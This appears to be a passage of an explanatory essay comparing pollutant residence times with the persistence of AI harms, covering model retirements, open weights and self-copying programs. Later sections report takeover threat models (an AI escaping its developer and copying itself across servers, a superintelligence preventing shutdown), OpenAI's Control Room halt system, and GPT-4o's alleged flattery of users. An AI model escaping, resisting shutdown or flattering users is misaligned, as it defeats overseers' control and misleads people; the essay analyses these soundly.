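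The ban was still effective. Lead in central London's air fell by more than 98%, from 500–600 nanograms per cubic metre in the early 1980s to about 300 later in the decade, about 20 in 2000 and 8 in the summer of 2018. If 32 to 43% of the remaining 8 nanograms came from petrol, old petrol lead now amounts to only about half a per cent of the concentration in the early 1980s. Lead's short residence time in the air was a good guide to nearly all of the decline, but what remains depends on the soil.

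What is left may still matter. The concentration has been flat since about 2010, at around 50 times the natural background, and researchers know of no safe level of exposure to lead. (Nor does clean air undo lasting injury to people who breathed the lead decades ago.)

London's soil resembles the bank of CFCs in old foam, except that much of the lead dust that traffic stirs up soon lands on the ground again. CFC-11 that escapes from foam never goes back. Resongles and Weiss estimate that between 45 and 800 kilograms of old lead circulate through London's air each year. The range is wide because estimates of how much road dust vehicles raise are very uncertain. This circulation removes little lead from the soil, and surface lead declines mainly when rain washes it away or something buries it.

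Estimates of how long lead persists in soil vary widely. *A Temporal Association between Accumulated Petrol (Gasoline) Lead Emissions and Motor Neuron*, an Australian study, cites an expected half-life of about 700 years for petrol lead in topsoil. But *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* reports that the median lead content of soil in New Orleans fell from 99 to 54 milligrams per kilogram in about 15 years, a half-life of only 17 years, and that lead in people's blood fell as well. The longer figure assumes that only slow geological processes cover or remove the lead, whereas people in cities also dig, build and bring in new soil. Still, lead concentrations in London have been flat since 2010, which doesn't suggest a half-life as short as 17 years there, and Resongles expects them to stay at that level for the next 50 years if nobody intervenes.

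Lead disappeared faster from the sea surface than from land. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that dissolved lead in the surface of the North Atlantic fell from more than 150 picomoles per kilogram in the 1970s to between 20 and 40 after the petrol phase-out. Although the particles had the same residence time in the air, the contamination lasted decades at the sea surface and perhaps centuries on land.

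Clean-up can shorten the wait. In New Orleans, covering contaminated ground with fresh soil reduced the lead in children's blood. The old lead is still there, but the cover keeps it out of the air and off children's hands. Washing streets would also help in crowded areas. Covering soil across a whole country is probably unrealistic.

### Acid rain and the calcium it removed

After sulphur dioxide emissions were cut, rain became less acidic about as quickly as one would expect for a gas that leaves the air in days. The longest North American record comes from Hubbard Brook, a research forest in New Hampshire where scientists first identified acid rain on the continent. In their chapter on acid rain's effects there, Driscoll and Fakharaei report that the average pH of rain and snow rose from 4.2 in 1964–65 to 5.1 in 2016–17. Because the pH scale is logarithmic, this means acidity fell by a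 factor of eight, to a level close to the natural background of about pH 5.2. Sulphate in the rain fell along with national emissions of sulphur dioxide.

The soil has not recovered as quickly as the rain. Soil particles hold calcium and magnesium loosely on their surfaces, where roots can reach them and they neutralise acid. Incoming acid displaces these nutrients, and water carries them into streams along with the sulphate. Over about 70 years, Hubbard Brook's soil lost more than half of its available calcium. Only the slow weathering of rock can replace most of it, because rain now brings in very little. As the calcium runs out, the acid dissolves aluminium instead, in forms toxic to fish.

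Soils also stored some of the sulphur that fell on them and began to release it as sulphate once the rain became cleaner, which kept streams acidic for longer. This delay is turning out to be shorter than the one caused by the loss of calcium. A reconstruction of Hubbard Brook's chemistry back to 1900, which a US government archive lists alongside *Forest recovery after deforestation is fueled by mineral weathering*, concludes that the stored sulphur is nearly gone while the lost calcium is not coming back at any useful speed. Other places may still have sulphur to lose. In Massachusetts, UMass Amherst's *2025 ARM Results* records sulphate still declining at nearly all of the long-term sites and calcium unchanged at most of them.

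Lakes and streams have recovered further than soils. In the mid-1980s, surveyors tested 1,469 lakes in the Adirondack Mountains of New York and found that 24% had a summer pH below 5.0 and 27% had no capacity left to neutralise acid. Another 21% had a capacity between 0 and 50 microequivalents per litre, low enough that a storm or the spring snowmelt could turn them acidic. Across 43 Adirondack lakes that researchers sampled repeatedly, the average capacity rose from 3 to 30 microequivalents per litre between 1984 and 2012, which was still in the vulnerable range.

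Snowmelt is a severe test of a stream's recovery because it sends a pulse of acid water downstream within days, which can kill fish in a stream that is harmless the rest of the year. Fuss, Driscoll and Campbell (2015) found that stream water at Hubbard Brook during snowmelt was improving at nearly the same rate as over the whole year (*Recovery from chronic and snowmelt acidification*).

Fish are returning as well. MidCurrent's *Adirondack Brook Trout Are Recolonizing Streams Lost to Acid Rain* (2026) describes a US Geological Survey study published in December 2025 that found brook trout in 33 of 42 streams in the western Adirondacks. More than half had none in the mid-1980s. Warming water now threatens the recovery.

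The recovered waters differ from the original ones. Many Adirondack streams are becoming very dilute because less sulphate is arriving and less calcium is left to wash out. *Widespread chemical dilution of streams continues* documents this dilution in records from 130 of them. *Recovery of acidified surface waters in response to reduced atmospheric pollution* (Jones, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 23 upland lakes and streams in Britain monitored since 1988. The water is much less acidic, but at most sites new species have replaced old ones without much increase in the total number of species. There are also signs that these communities are not simply reversing the changes they went through as the water acidified, possibly because of extra nitrogen and a warmer climate.

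The newest result from Hubbard Brook makes it harder to judge recovery from streams. Emily Bernhardt and colleagues compared six decades of records from three neighbouring valleys. Foresters had clear-cut one in 1983 and let it regrow, researchers had spread more than 45 tonnes of calcium silicate over another in 1999, and the third had received only the acid rain. Cary Institute's *Forests recovering from acid rain mine rocks for nutrients* reports that the stream in the clear-cut valley has been far less acidic than the other two since 1987, and has carried away more calcium and silica than the stream in the treated valley.

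Bernhardt and colleagues attribute this to the regrowing trees. The trees were short of phosphorus and other nutrients, so they put more energy into roots and soil microbes that break down rock. Breaking down rock also frees calcium, which the trees need less urgently and which washes into the stream. The stream becomes less acidic, while the soil goes on losing its ability to neutralise acid. Anyone who measured only the stream would have thought the valley was recovering well, yet its soil would be very vulnerable if acid rain returned. The researchers inferred the roots' role after finding no long-term change in how much water left the valleys or which way it flowed, and did not observe it directly over the 40 years.

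Direct measurements of soil are also mixed. Scientific American reports that a team repeated soil tests that colleagues had done 8 to 24 years earlier at 27 forest sites in the north-eastern United States and eastern Canada. The top layer had begun to recover. In the mineral layer below, the share of binding sites that held calcium and similar nutrients had fallen at a third of the forest sites and risen at none.

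Red spruce and sugar maple, which grow in the same forests, show how much recovery depends on the route a pollutant takes. Acid mist harmed red spruce mainly by washing calcium out of its needles, which left them easily damaged by frost. More than half of the large spruces in the Adirondacks and Vermont's Green Mountains died from the 1960s onwards. The mist has since become cleaner and the surviving trees are growing well, though milder winters have also helped. Acid pollution harmed sugar maple through the soil, and the tree still grows poorly. Driscoll, in a talk on the legacies of acid rain, counts the damage to spruce as reversible and attributes the maple's poor growth to the slow return of soil calcium.

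If a lack of calcium is slowing recovery, replacing it should speed it up, and at Hubbard Brook it did. The US Forest Service reports that sugar maples on treated ground grew larger, healthier leaves, used more water and suffered less winter injury. But R&D World notes that the experiment also had major unexpected effects that took a decade to emerge, mainly a surge of nitrogen from the soil into the stream. Adding calcium can therefore replace what a forest has lost without returning the forest to its earlier state.

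### Warming after emissions stop

Carbon dioxide leaves the air slowly, and the climate also responds slowly. Climate scientists call the change in global temperature after carbon dioxide emissions stop the zero emissions commitment. *Is there warming in the pipeline?* (MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues, 2020) compared it across 18 climate models. In each model, carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year until total emissions reached 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, and then emissions stopped abruptly.

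Fifty years after emissions stopped, the carbon dioxide concentration had fallen by 52 to 91 parts per million across the models, with an average of 76. A typical model would have had about 540 parts per million when emissions stopped, compared with 285 before industrialisation, so nearly 30% of the excess had gone. The median change in temperature was only −0.05 °C, with a range from 0.36 °C of cooling to 0.29 °C of further warming.

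The reason lies in the planet's energy budget. Let F be the forcing from carbon dioxide, T the warming so far, N the flow of heat into the ocean, and λ the extra heat that the Earth sends to space for each degree of warming. Then

F = λT + N, so T = (F − N)/λ.

The ocean absorbs heat as it warms, which holds the surface temperature down. After emissions stop, the radiative forcing (F) falls because land and sea take up carbon dioxide, and the ocean's heat uptake (N) falls because the ocean gets closer to its final temperature. Surface warming is (F − N)/λ, where λ is how much more heat the planet loses to space per degree of warming. If λ is 1.2 watts per square metre per degree, and F falls from 3.5 to 2.7 watts per square metre while N falls from 1.3 to 0.5, the warming is 1.8 °C both before and after.

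No law of physics requires the two declines to match. In every model that MacDougall and colleagues analysed this way, the ocean took up too little carbon on its own to offset the warming from its declining heat uptake, so the outcome over the first few decades depended heavily on plants and soils. Their effects vary widely between models, many of which leave out thawing permafrost or shortages of soil nutrients. The best single estimate is that temperature stays level, but modest warming or cooling would not be surprising.

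Later work has mostly supported it. *flat10MIP* (Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic history, with emissions of 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year for a century before the stop. Temperatures again stayed roughly level, and the changes after 50 years, up or down, were about 30% smaller on average than in the earlier runs. *Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment* (2026), a follow-up by Sanderson and others, separates the two effects in ten models. Fifty years after the stop, the ocean's delayed warming adds about 0.2 °C and the fall in carbon dioxide subtracts about 0.2 °C. The warming effect varies between models more than twice as much as the cooling effect.

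In *Revised estimates of temperature changes under net zero CO2 emissions*, Borowiak, King and colleagues (2025) filtered out more of the natural variation in the model runs and found slightly more cooling, with a median change of −0.19 °C after 50 years. That is still small compared with the warming that remains.

The balance may not hold in a much hotter world. When MacDougall and colleagues doubled total emissions to 2,000 billion tonnes, they found an average of 0.10 °C of further warming after 50 years, although not all the same models took part. *State Dependence of Zero Emissions Commitment (ZEC) in Multi-Model TIPMIP Simulations* (Gibbs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary results in which temperatures stay nearly level if emissions stop at or below 2 °C of warming, but most models show continued warming if emissions stop later.

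In all these runs, only carbon dioxide emissions stop. If people also stopped emitting sulphur dioxide, its cooling effect would disappear within weeks, and the Earth would warm at first, then cool somewhat as shorter-lived greenhouse gases declined.

Sea level responds even more slowly. In the worked example, 0.5 watts per square metre still flows into the ocean after 50 years, so the water keeps expanding even though the surface air is no warmer. Glaciers and ice sheets also keep melting at a constant temperature if it is too high for them. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Science Behind Sea Level Rise*, air temperature will probably stop rising when emissions stop, but sea level will not.

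Nauels, Nicholls and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-century global and regional sea-level rise commitments from cumulative greenhouse gas emissions*, estimated how much future rise each period of emissions causes. Under current policies, emissions between 2020 and 2050 would add about 0.3 metres to sea level in 2300 (likely range 0.2 to 0.5). If emissions continued on that path until 2090 and then stopped, they would add about 0.8 metres in 2300, two centuries after they ended. Very strict cuts could avoid 0.6 metres of that rise.

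Removing carbon dioxide would clear it from the air faster, but it would not immediately undo the delay caused by the ocean. Sanderson and colleagues also simulated people gradually ending their emissions and then removing carbon, so that after 300 years they had removed as much as they had emitted. The surface ended between 0.7 °C cooler and 0.5 °C warmer than it began, depending on the model. The ocean still held 120 to 220 billion tonnes of the added carbon, while the land held no extra carbon or slightly less than at the start. The air must therefore have contained less carbon dioxide than before the first emissions, yet in some models the surface was still warmer.

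### Where residence time sets the pace

Ozone re-forms in the stratosphere far faster than the chlorine that destroys it disappears. Sunlight splits oxygen molecules, and the free atoms join other oxygen molecules to make ozone, which winds carry from the tropics towards the poles. The Antarctic ozone hole opens each southern spring and fills in within months, but it opens again the next year because the chlorine is still there.

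In the formula for the slowest link, this is close to the table's second row, with a lifetime of 52 years and a recovery time of one year. Ignoring the recovery time would change the result after 50 years only from 39% to 38%. The lifetimes of the CFCs therefore determine the pace of recovery from gas already in the air. The main complication is earlier in the chain, where old foam and chemical plants are still leaking.

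Residence time determines how long recovery takes when emissions have actually stopped, the harm comes from what is currently in the air, and the damaged system heals faster than the air clears. Carbon dioxide has no single lifetime, so its whole decline curve has to be used instead. If the pollutant has moved into another reservoir or the system heals slowly, the time the air takes to reach a harmless level is only a lower bound on recovery time, and the actual time can be much longer. At Hubbard Brook, the lower bound for the sugar maples is a matter of days, but they still have not recovered after decades.

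Even the lower bound applies only if nobody intervenes. Adding lime to an acidified lake can make the water fit for fish while acid rain is still falling, but the liming has to continue until the rain is clean and the surrounding soil has recovered.

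## What a residence time for AI would have to measure

Residence time, a term from the study of air, water and other reservoirs, has no agreed definition for AI. Applying it to AI means deciding what to count. The nearest published equivalent may be *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026), which ranks 11 categories of harm by how irreversible they are and describes how long each tends to last. Such a ranking doesn't give the rate at which any harm fades.

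For a residence time to predict how soon AI harm eases after its source stops, five conditions have to hold.

1. There is a countable stock, such as copies of a program or pages on the web.
2. Somebody can stop the source that adds to it.
3. Some process keeps reducing the stock without anyone making a fresh decision.
4. The harm rises and falls with the stock.
5. The damaged system can recover.

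A countable stock and a loss process are enough to define a residence time. The other conditions make it useful for predicting recovery, and they resemble the assumptions behind using a pollutant's residence time for the same purpose.

The condition about decisions hardly arises with pollutants, because rain washes lead out of the air whatever anybody decides. But when a company decides to delete a model, the model disappears all at once, so there is no earlier rate of loss to extrapolate from. Many separate decisions can still add up to a fairly steady rate. Each owner of an old refrigerator chooses when to scrap it, yet researchers can estimate how many are scrapped each year. This kind of rate is less dependable than a chemical one, because a new law or a better product can change it quickly.

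### Models, outputs and effects

AI leaves behind three stocks. Models are the copies of a system's trained parameters, whether running or stored. Outputs are the text, images and code that models have produced and people have kept. Effects are changes in people and institutions, such as a false belief, a lost job or a ruined reputation.

Comparisons between AI and pollution often don't specify which stock they mean. Cory Doctorow, in Pluralistic's *Code is a liability (not an asset)* (2026), calls AI "the asbestos we're shoveling into the walls of our high-tech society". He means AI-written code, which is an output. The Berkman Klein Center (2020) reported an earlier asbestos comparison by the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain. He worried that badly designed AI in health care could cause widespread harm that might not show at first, and that harm is an effect.

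The stocks form a chain, like the one from air to soil to stream. As a made-up example, suppose models drop out of use with a lifetime of 2 years, their outputs stay online with a lifetime of 10 years, and both stocks are steady when developers stop releasing models. Five years later, 8% of the models are still in use, but by the formula for the slowest link, 74% of the outputs are still online. Counting only models would make the problem look nearly over.

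A model isn't used up by producing outputs, so one surviving copy can go on producing them indefinitely. In this respect it is more like a working chemical plant, which can go on leaking feedstock, than a bank of CFCs, which shrinks as it leaks.

### Five test cases

| Case | Countable stock? | Can the source stop? | Loss without fresh decisions? | Does harm follow the stock? | Can the damaged system recover? |
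|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chatbot, withdrawn overnight | Yes | Yes | No | Only harm from current use | Depends on the harm |
| Open-weight model, already downloaded | Poorly | No | Partly | Follows use, not copies | Depends on the harm |
| False claim copied across websites | Roughly | Partly | Partly | Loosely | Partly |
| Published secret | Rarely | Yes | Hardly | No | Sometimes |
| Program that copies itself | In principle | Only by stopping the copies | Partly | Often | Usually |

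A hosted model runs only on its provider's computers, so the provider can withdraw it. Use then drops to zero overnight, which leaves no decay curve to fit. One could average the service lives of many withdrawn models, but the result would describe how long companies tend to keep models running and would not predict when the next one will be withdrawn. A provider that keeps the parameters can also switch the model on again. Withdrawal does not remove the text the model wrote or the beliefs its users formed, which are separate stocks.

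Anyone can download, keep and run the parameters of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such releases irreversible because nobody can recall the parameters. Nobody can stop the source of new copies either, since any owner can pass one on. But copies still disappear as owners delete them, disks fail, and people move to newer models.

Counting the harmful models still in circulation is difficult, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists tools for tracing them as a research priority. Developers can put an identifying pattern into a model's parameters, but according to the *International AI Safety Report*, nobody has yet found a dependable way to make the pattern survive modification. It is also unclear which models to count, because people build new models by further training existing ones, and a derivative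 may keep the dangerous ability of a parent that nobody uses any more.

Even a perfect count of a model's copies would be a poor guide to harm. Removing 99% of the lead in the air removes about 99% of the lead that people breathe in, but if 99 of 100 copies of a model disappear, the last one can serve the same users or be copied another 99 times. The amount of use is therefore a better stock to measure, though it is harder to observe on private computers.

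Suppose a chatbot invents an accusation against a real person and websites repeat it. A researcher could count how many of those pages remain each year. Withdrawing the chatbot would stop it from inventing more accusations, but the sites could keep copying this one from each other. Some pages do disappear as sites close or editors remove them. But the harm depends more on readers than on the number of pages, because one prominent page can reach more people than a thousand obscure ones, and a reader may still believe the claim after the page is gone. The lifetime of the pages is at best a lower bound on how long the harm lasts.

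Residence time fits a single irreversible act worst. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exactly restoring what an AI agent (a system that takes actions with software tools) has changed. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is responsible must already be able to restore it without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. Publishing a secret fails the last requirement as soon as one outsider reads it. The paper therefore puts deliberately sending content to outsiders in the least reversible of its five classes, even if the sender can delete the message. Saving a copy beforehand can make a private file edit reversible, but it can't undo a disclosure.

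The harm from a disclosure may still end when the secret stops being useful. A leaked password is useless once its owner changes it, but a patient can't change a leaked medical history. How long a secret remains useful has little to do with how many people know it.

Waghmare and Sufi also found that restoring a system to an earlier state can cause damage. In one database test, an agent created a table and someone then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the added row.

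### A program that copies itself

With a program that copies itself, the stock is also the source. Let N be the number of running copies, g the number of new copies that each one makes per day, and τ the average time before a copy stops running, because somebody removes it or its computer fails. Then

dN/dt = (g − 1/τ)N,

and the number after t days is the starting number times exp[(g − 1/τ)t]. Suppose that copies last 10 days on average.

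| New copies per copy per day | Copies made in an average life | What happens to the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Falls, with an adjustment time of 10 days |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | Falls, with an adjustment time of 20 days |
| 0.09 | 0.9 | Falls, with an adjustment time of 100 days |
| 0.10 | 1 | Stays level |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | Doubles every 14 days |

A single copy has a residence time of 10 days in every row. As with carbon dioxide, how long one unit stays is a poor guide to how long the excess lasts. When copies are made faster than they are lost, the excess has no decay time, and arresting the program's author does not change that.

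Growth eventually stops because the program has fewer computers left to infect. If only K computers are vulnerable and copies land on them at random, copying slows in proportion to the share already infected, and the number of infected computers settles at K × [1 − 1/(gτ)]. In the last row of the table, that is a third of the vulnerable computers. The number stays at that level until someone changes one of the rates.

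People dealt with the internet worms of the 2000s by changing the rates. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, credits better software, automated testing and faster patching rather than restrictions on access to computers. Patches leave a worm fewer computers to infect, which lowers g. Near the threshold, a modest improvement is enough to stop the growth. Lowering g from 0.15 to 0.09 turns a doubling every fortnight into a slow decline. A capable AI system might be harder to suppress than a worm if it could alter itself to get around the patches, since neither rate would then stay fixed.

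The equation also applies to the false accusation, with websites in place of computers. If each page leads to more than one copy before it disappears, the accusation spreads even though every page is short-lived.

### AI as a forever chemical

PFAS are synthetic chemicals found in raincoats, food packaging and drinking water. People call them forever chemicals because they hardly break down. According to Scientific American, many researchers now think persistence alone should be grounds for regulating a chemical, because any release is likely to be irreversible.

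*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* is mostly about harm that people discover late, rather than about persistence. Around 1961, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont linked low doses of PFAS to enlarged livers in rats. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. The essay's AI example is software that consistently ranks certain job candidates a little lower. No single ranking looks like an injury, but the disadvantage accumulates. The example is in effect an argument against the condition that harm follows the current stock, because the damage depends on past exposure and may continue after employers drop the software. The essay also expresses doubt that anyone can yet measure the exposure well.

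The essay itself contains a good objection to the comparison, which is that regulators face a reasonably finite set of chemicals, while AI models multiply and a small modification can change how safe one is. Toxicologists could study the same PFAS molecule for 60 years, but evidence about one model may not apply to its successor. The comparison is also weak as a claim about the persistence of hosted models, which disappear when their providers stop running them. It is more plausible for the models' outputs and effects.

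### Switching from repair to prevention

Some harms may last so long that repair is not a realistic policy. *Beyond Remediation* (Duseja, 2026) proposes a threshold called the Systemic Irreversibility Baseline. It defines a harm as effectively irreversible if nobody can restore the damaged system to "functional equivalence" within a period that matters for governance. This is close to the IPCC's definition, which also judges irreversibility against a stated time scale. The paper's main cases are synthetic misinformation, AI-generated defamation and the loss of jobs to automation.

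Duseja's proposal keeps ordinary remedies for harms that people can repair. It applies strict liability, which makes a company pay whether or not it was careless, to irreversible harms that stay local. For irreversible harms that spread through society, it calls for safeguards before release, such as human oversight that investigators can trace and records of where content came from. For jobs that disappear because automation works as intended, Duseja recommends economic transition policy. He presents these measures as additions to existing regulation.

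The Baseline therefore accepts that a damaged system can recover in some cases but not in others. It is hard to tell these cases apart in advance. A town that loses its clerical jobs might take 20 years to recover. A government planning five years ahead would consider that loss irreversible, but one planning 30 years ahead would not. Without measured recovery times, regulators would have to guess, and for a new technology there may be nothing to measure until the harm has happened.

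The case for prevention is clearer when the harm plainly can't be undone. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) divides the harm an AI agent may do into reversible and irreversible parts. It compares three controls: review that catches harmful actions, the ability to undo harm, and prevention, which removes the agent's means of doing harm. It shows formally that neither of the first two can substitute for prevention against the irreversible part. This result follows fairly directly from how the paper defines the controls, but it is a useful warning against relying on a good backup system to protect against every kind of harm.

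Irreversibility matters even when harm is unlikely. As *Metis AI* (2026) explains, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping options open has value while information is still arriving. Suppose a company is considering releasing a model's parameters, with an 80% chance that the model is safe and brings a benefit of 20, and a 20% chance that it does permanent harm of 60. Releasing it now has a positive expected value of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4. If a year of testing would establish whether the model is safe but reduce the benefit by a quarter, waiting has a higher expected value of 0.8 × 15 = 12, because the company would release the model only if it were safe.

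If the company hosted the model instead, it might be able to withdraw it in time to limit the harm to 5. Releasing it immediately would then be worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 5 = 15, and waiting would be a mistake, even though the same risk of harm justifies delay in the other case.

### Resilience after release

Narayanan and Kapoor assume that powerful models will spread. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues against nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can obtain such models, because the knowledge needed to train them is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. Their 2026 follow-up estimates that restrictions would delay the spread of a new capability by a few months at most. They also worry about relying on a few approved models, because one flaw could then expose every product built on them.

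Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit damage and recover from it. Phishing is their clearest example. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so training a model to refuse won't help much. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work whether a person or a model wrote the message. In terms of the five conditions, Narayanan and Kapoor largely give up on stopping the source and focus on recovery. They also want to weaken the link between stock and harm, much as New Orleans did by covering lead-contaminated ground with clean soil.

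The journalist Derek Thompson objects that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee, which could justify governments blocking some releases. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* adds that a gradual start doesn't prove later effects will resemble those of earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some of their own measures, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) harder to control. They also admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and that governments have been slow to pay for improvements. Their case is convincing for worms and phishing, where defenders can patch, filter and try again. It is much weaker for a published secret, and it doesn't hold if a failure kills the people who would make the repairs.

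### A failure that allows no second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of halting work on superintelligence, think building it would cause that kind of failure. They write in their 2025 book, quoted in Lawfare, that if anyone builds one with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." They reject the condition that the damaged system can recover, and they would also reject the condition that somebody can stop the source, since a superintelligence could prevent people from switching it off.

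In *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky uses the Viking 1 lander on Mars to show that a means of repair can't fix a fault that disables it. The lander's engineers had planned for mistakes by letting it accept new software by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, which accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could then no longer receive any corrections, including one to fix the antenna.

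Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, had already argued in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that people can learn from failures that don't kill everyone, and that engineers sometimes get hard things right on the first try, as with the moon landing. Yudkowsky agrees that people learn something from smaller failures but doubts that they learn enough. His example is the Mars Observer probe, which NASA lost in 1993, probably because fuel vapour had leaked and built up over 11 months in zero gravity. No test on Earth had reproduced those conditions. He argues that tests on AI systems too weak to overpower humanity likewise can't reproduce what a stronger system would do.

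If an AI system has the power to kill everyone and uses it, there is no recovery time to measure. People disagree about how likely that is and how far lessons from weaker systems apply to more powerful ones, and the examples of the space probes and the moon landing can't settle that disagreement.

Carlsmith also thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI system ever has that much power. Several systems could still do damage separately, and recovery time matters for that danger too. He imagines one AI system escaping from its developer and copying itself across servers in one country, and another later doing the same elsewhere. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have contained the first and regained full control before the second begins, but if they are a few days apart, people may have to deal with both at once.

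## How long AI models stay in use

Companies usually retire a hosted model one to two years after releasing it. They publish the dates in advance because customers' software sends requests to the model, and those requests fail once the model is retired. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's *Deprecations*, Google's *Gemini deprecations*, and the newer lists that OpenAI and Google keep for developers.

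| Model | Released | Leaves the company's API | Time in service | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 months | 2 months |
| GPT-4o, first version | May 2024 | October 2026 | 29 months | 6 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | October 2026 | 22 months | 6 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 months | 3 months |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months | 4 months |
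| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 months | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 months | 2 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months | 2 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | April 2027 | 17 months | 6 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | October 2026 | 8 weeks | Same day |

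(Anthropic makes the Claude models, Google makes Gemini, and OpenAI makes the rest. Release dates for Claude and OpenAI models come from the dates in their names, so they are approximate.)

Anthropic has retired 11 models that it released since the start of 2024. They lasted about 16 months on average, and every one lasted roughly a year or more. If they had been retired at a constant proportional rate with the same average, more than half would have gone in the first year. Their lifetimes therefore do not follow an exponential curve, and a model becomes more likely to be retired as it ages. The average is a little too low because it leaves out models that are still running.

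A model can remain available after its developer's official shutdown date. Cloud companies that resell models set their own schedules, and Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* listed an August 2026 shutdown for Claude 3 Haiku, four months after Anthropic stopped serving it. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity to customers who want to keep using a model after its shutdown.

On the day Google withdrew Gemini 3.7 Flash, it began sending all requests to the successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, so customers' programs kept running but with a different model answering. Google stopped accepting new users for the older Gemini 2.5 models in September 2026 but still serves existing ones. This is the closest a hosted model comes to a pollutant that is no longer being emitted. Counting the remaining users over the following years would give a decay curve.

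### Seconds to stop, months to move

A company can stop its own systems far faster than its customers can stop using them. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts the output of any research job within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Each job needs permission whenever it requests more output from a model, according to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Once a monitoring system has flagged the job, its next request fails. The delay can reach 35 seconds because the computers store permissions briefly before checking them again. If Control Room breaks down, every job it covers loses permission.

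Control Room covers research, and OpenAI has separate ways to take down its public models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages.

Customers need notice before a model is retired so they can test a replacement on their own tasks, compare its cost and rewrite whatever depended on the old model's behavior. OpenAI promises six months' notice for its general models and Anthropic promises 60 days, but OpenAI reserves the right to move faster for safety or legal reasons. In October 2026 it gave only three months' notice for the remaining versions of GPT-4o and for GPT-4.1. An emergency shutdown is therefore possible at any time, but it would break customers' software.

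### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o is the clearest case of users delaying a model's retirement. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but reversed the decision within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The company made its newer models friendlier and easier to customise, then removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT permanently on 13 February 2026. By then, only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day.

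The protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. Even a 0.1% share is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The share also reflects OpenAI's choice of default, since people had to select the old model themselves.

OpenAI has removed GPT-4o more slowly from the API than from ChatGPT. It removed one version in February 2026 and the first version in October, and plans to remove the last text versions on 14 January 2027. Developers could therefore still build on GPT-4o for most of a year after ordinary users had lost it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some users were making their own substitutes.

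A critic quoted by VentureBeat blamed the protests on a flaw in the model, saying that training had made GPT-4o so good at flattering people and mirroring their feelings that they fought its retirement. If so, the people whom a model affects worst may also do the most to keep it running, without any intent on the model's part. But people also protest when a company changes a product they simply like, so the protests alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

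### Preserved weights

Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights (the trained parameters) of its retired models long term, and it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. It retires models to free computing capacity for new ones, but acknowledges that users then have to switch and researchers lose models they were studying. It also lists risks to safety and to the models' welfare.

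A preserved model has no users, but one stored copy is enough to restart it. It resembles a sealed container of CFC-11, which adds nothing to the air unless somebody opens or steals it. Preserving a model also has a benefit that storing CFCs lacks, because researchers can test the model if a harm it caused comes to light years later.

### Downloaded copies

An open-weight model has no retirement date, because its publisher can delete the download page but not the copies other people have saved. CFCs similarly remained in foam after factories stopped making them. Unlike the amount of CFCs in foam, the number of copies doesn't necessarily fall over time.

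The largest record of downloads comes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* analyses its weekly figures from June 2020 to August 2025. Hugging Face counts at most one download per user per model per day. The researchers excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 models, out of 1.88 million, accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

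Models from before 2023 still account for a surprisingly large share of the raw download count, mostly because old software keeps fetching them automatically. For example, an automatic test by the developers of vLLM, a program for running models, downloads a small model called OPT-125M, which hardly anyone uses. To exclude such traffic, the main analysis counts a download only if the model is less than a year old. This is sensible for ranking what is popular now, but every model's count drops to zero after a year, so the filtered figures can't show how long models stay in use.

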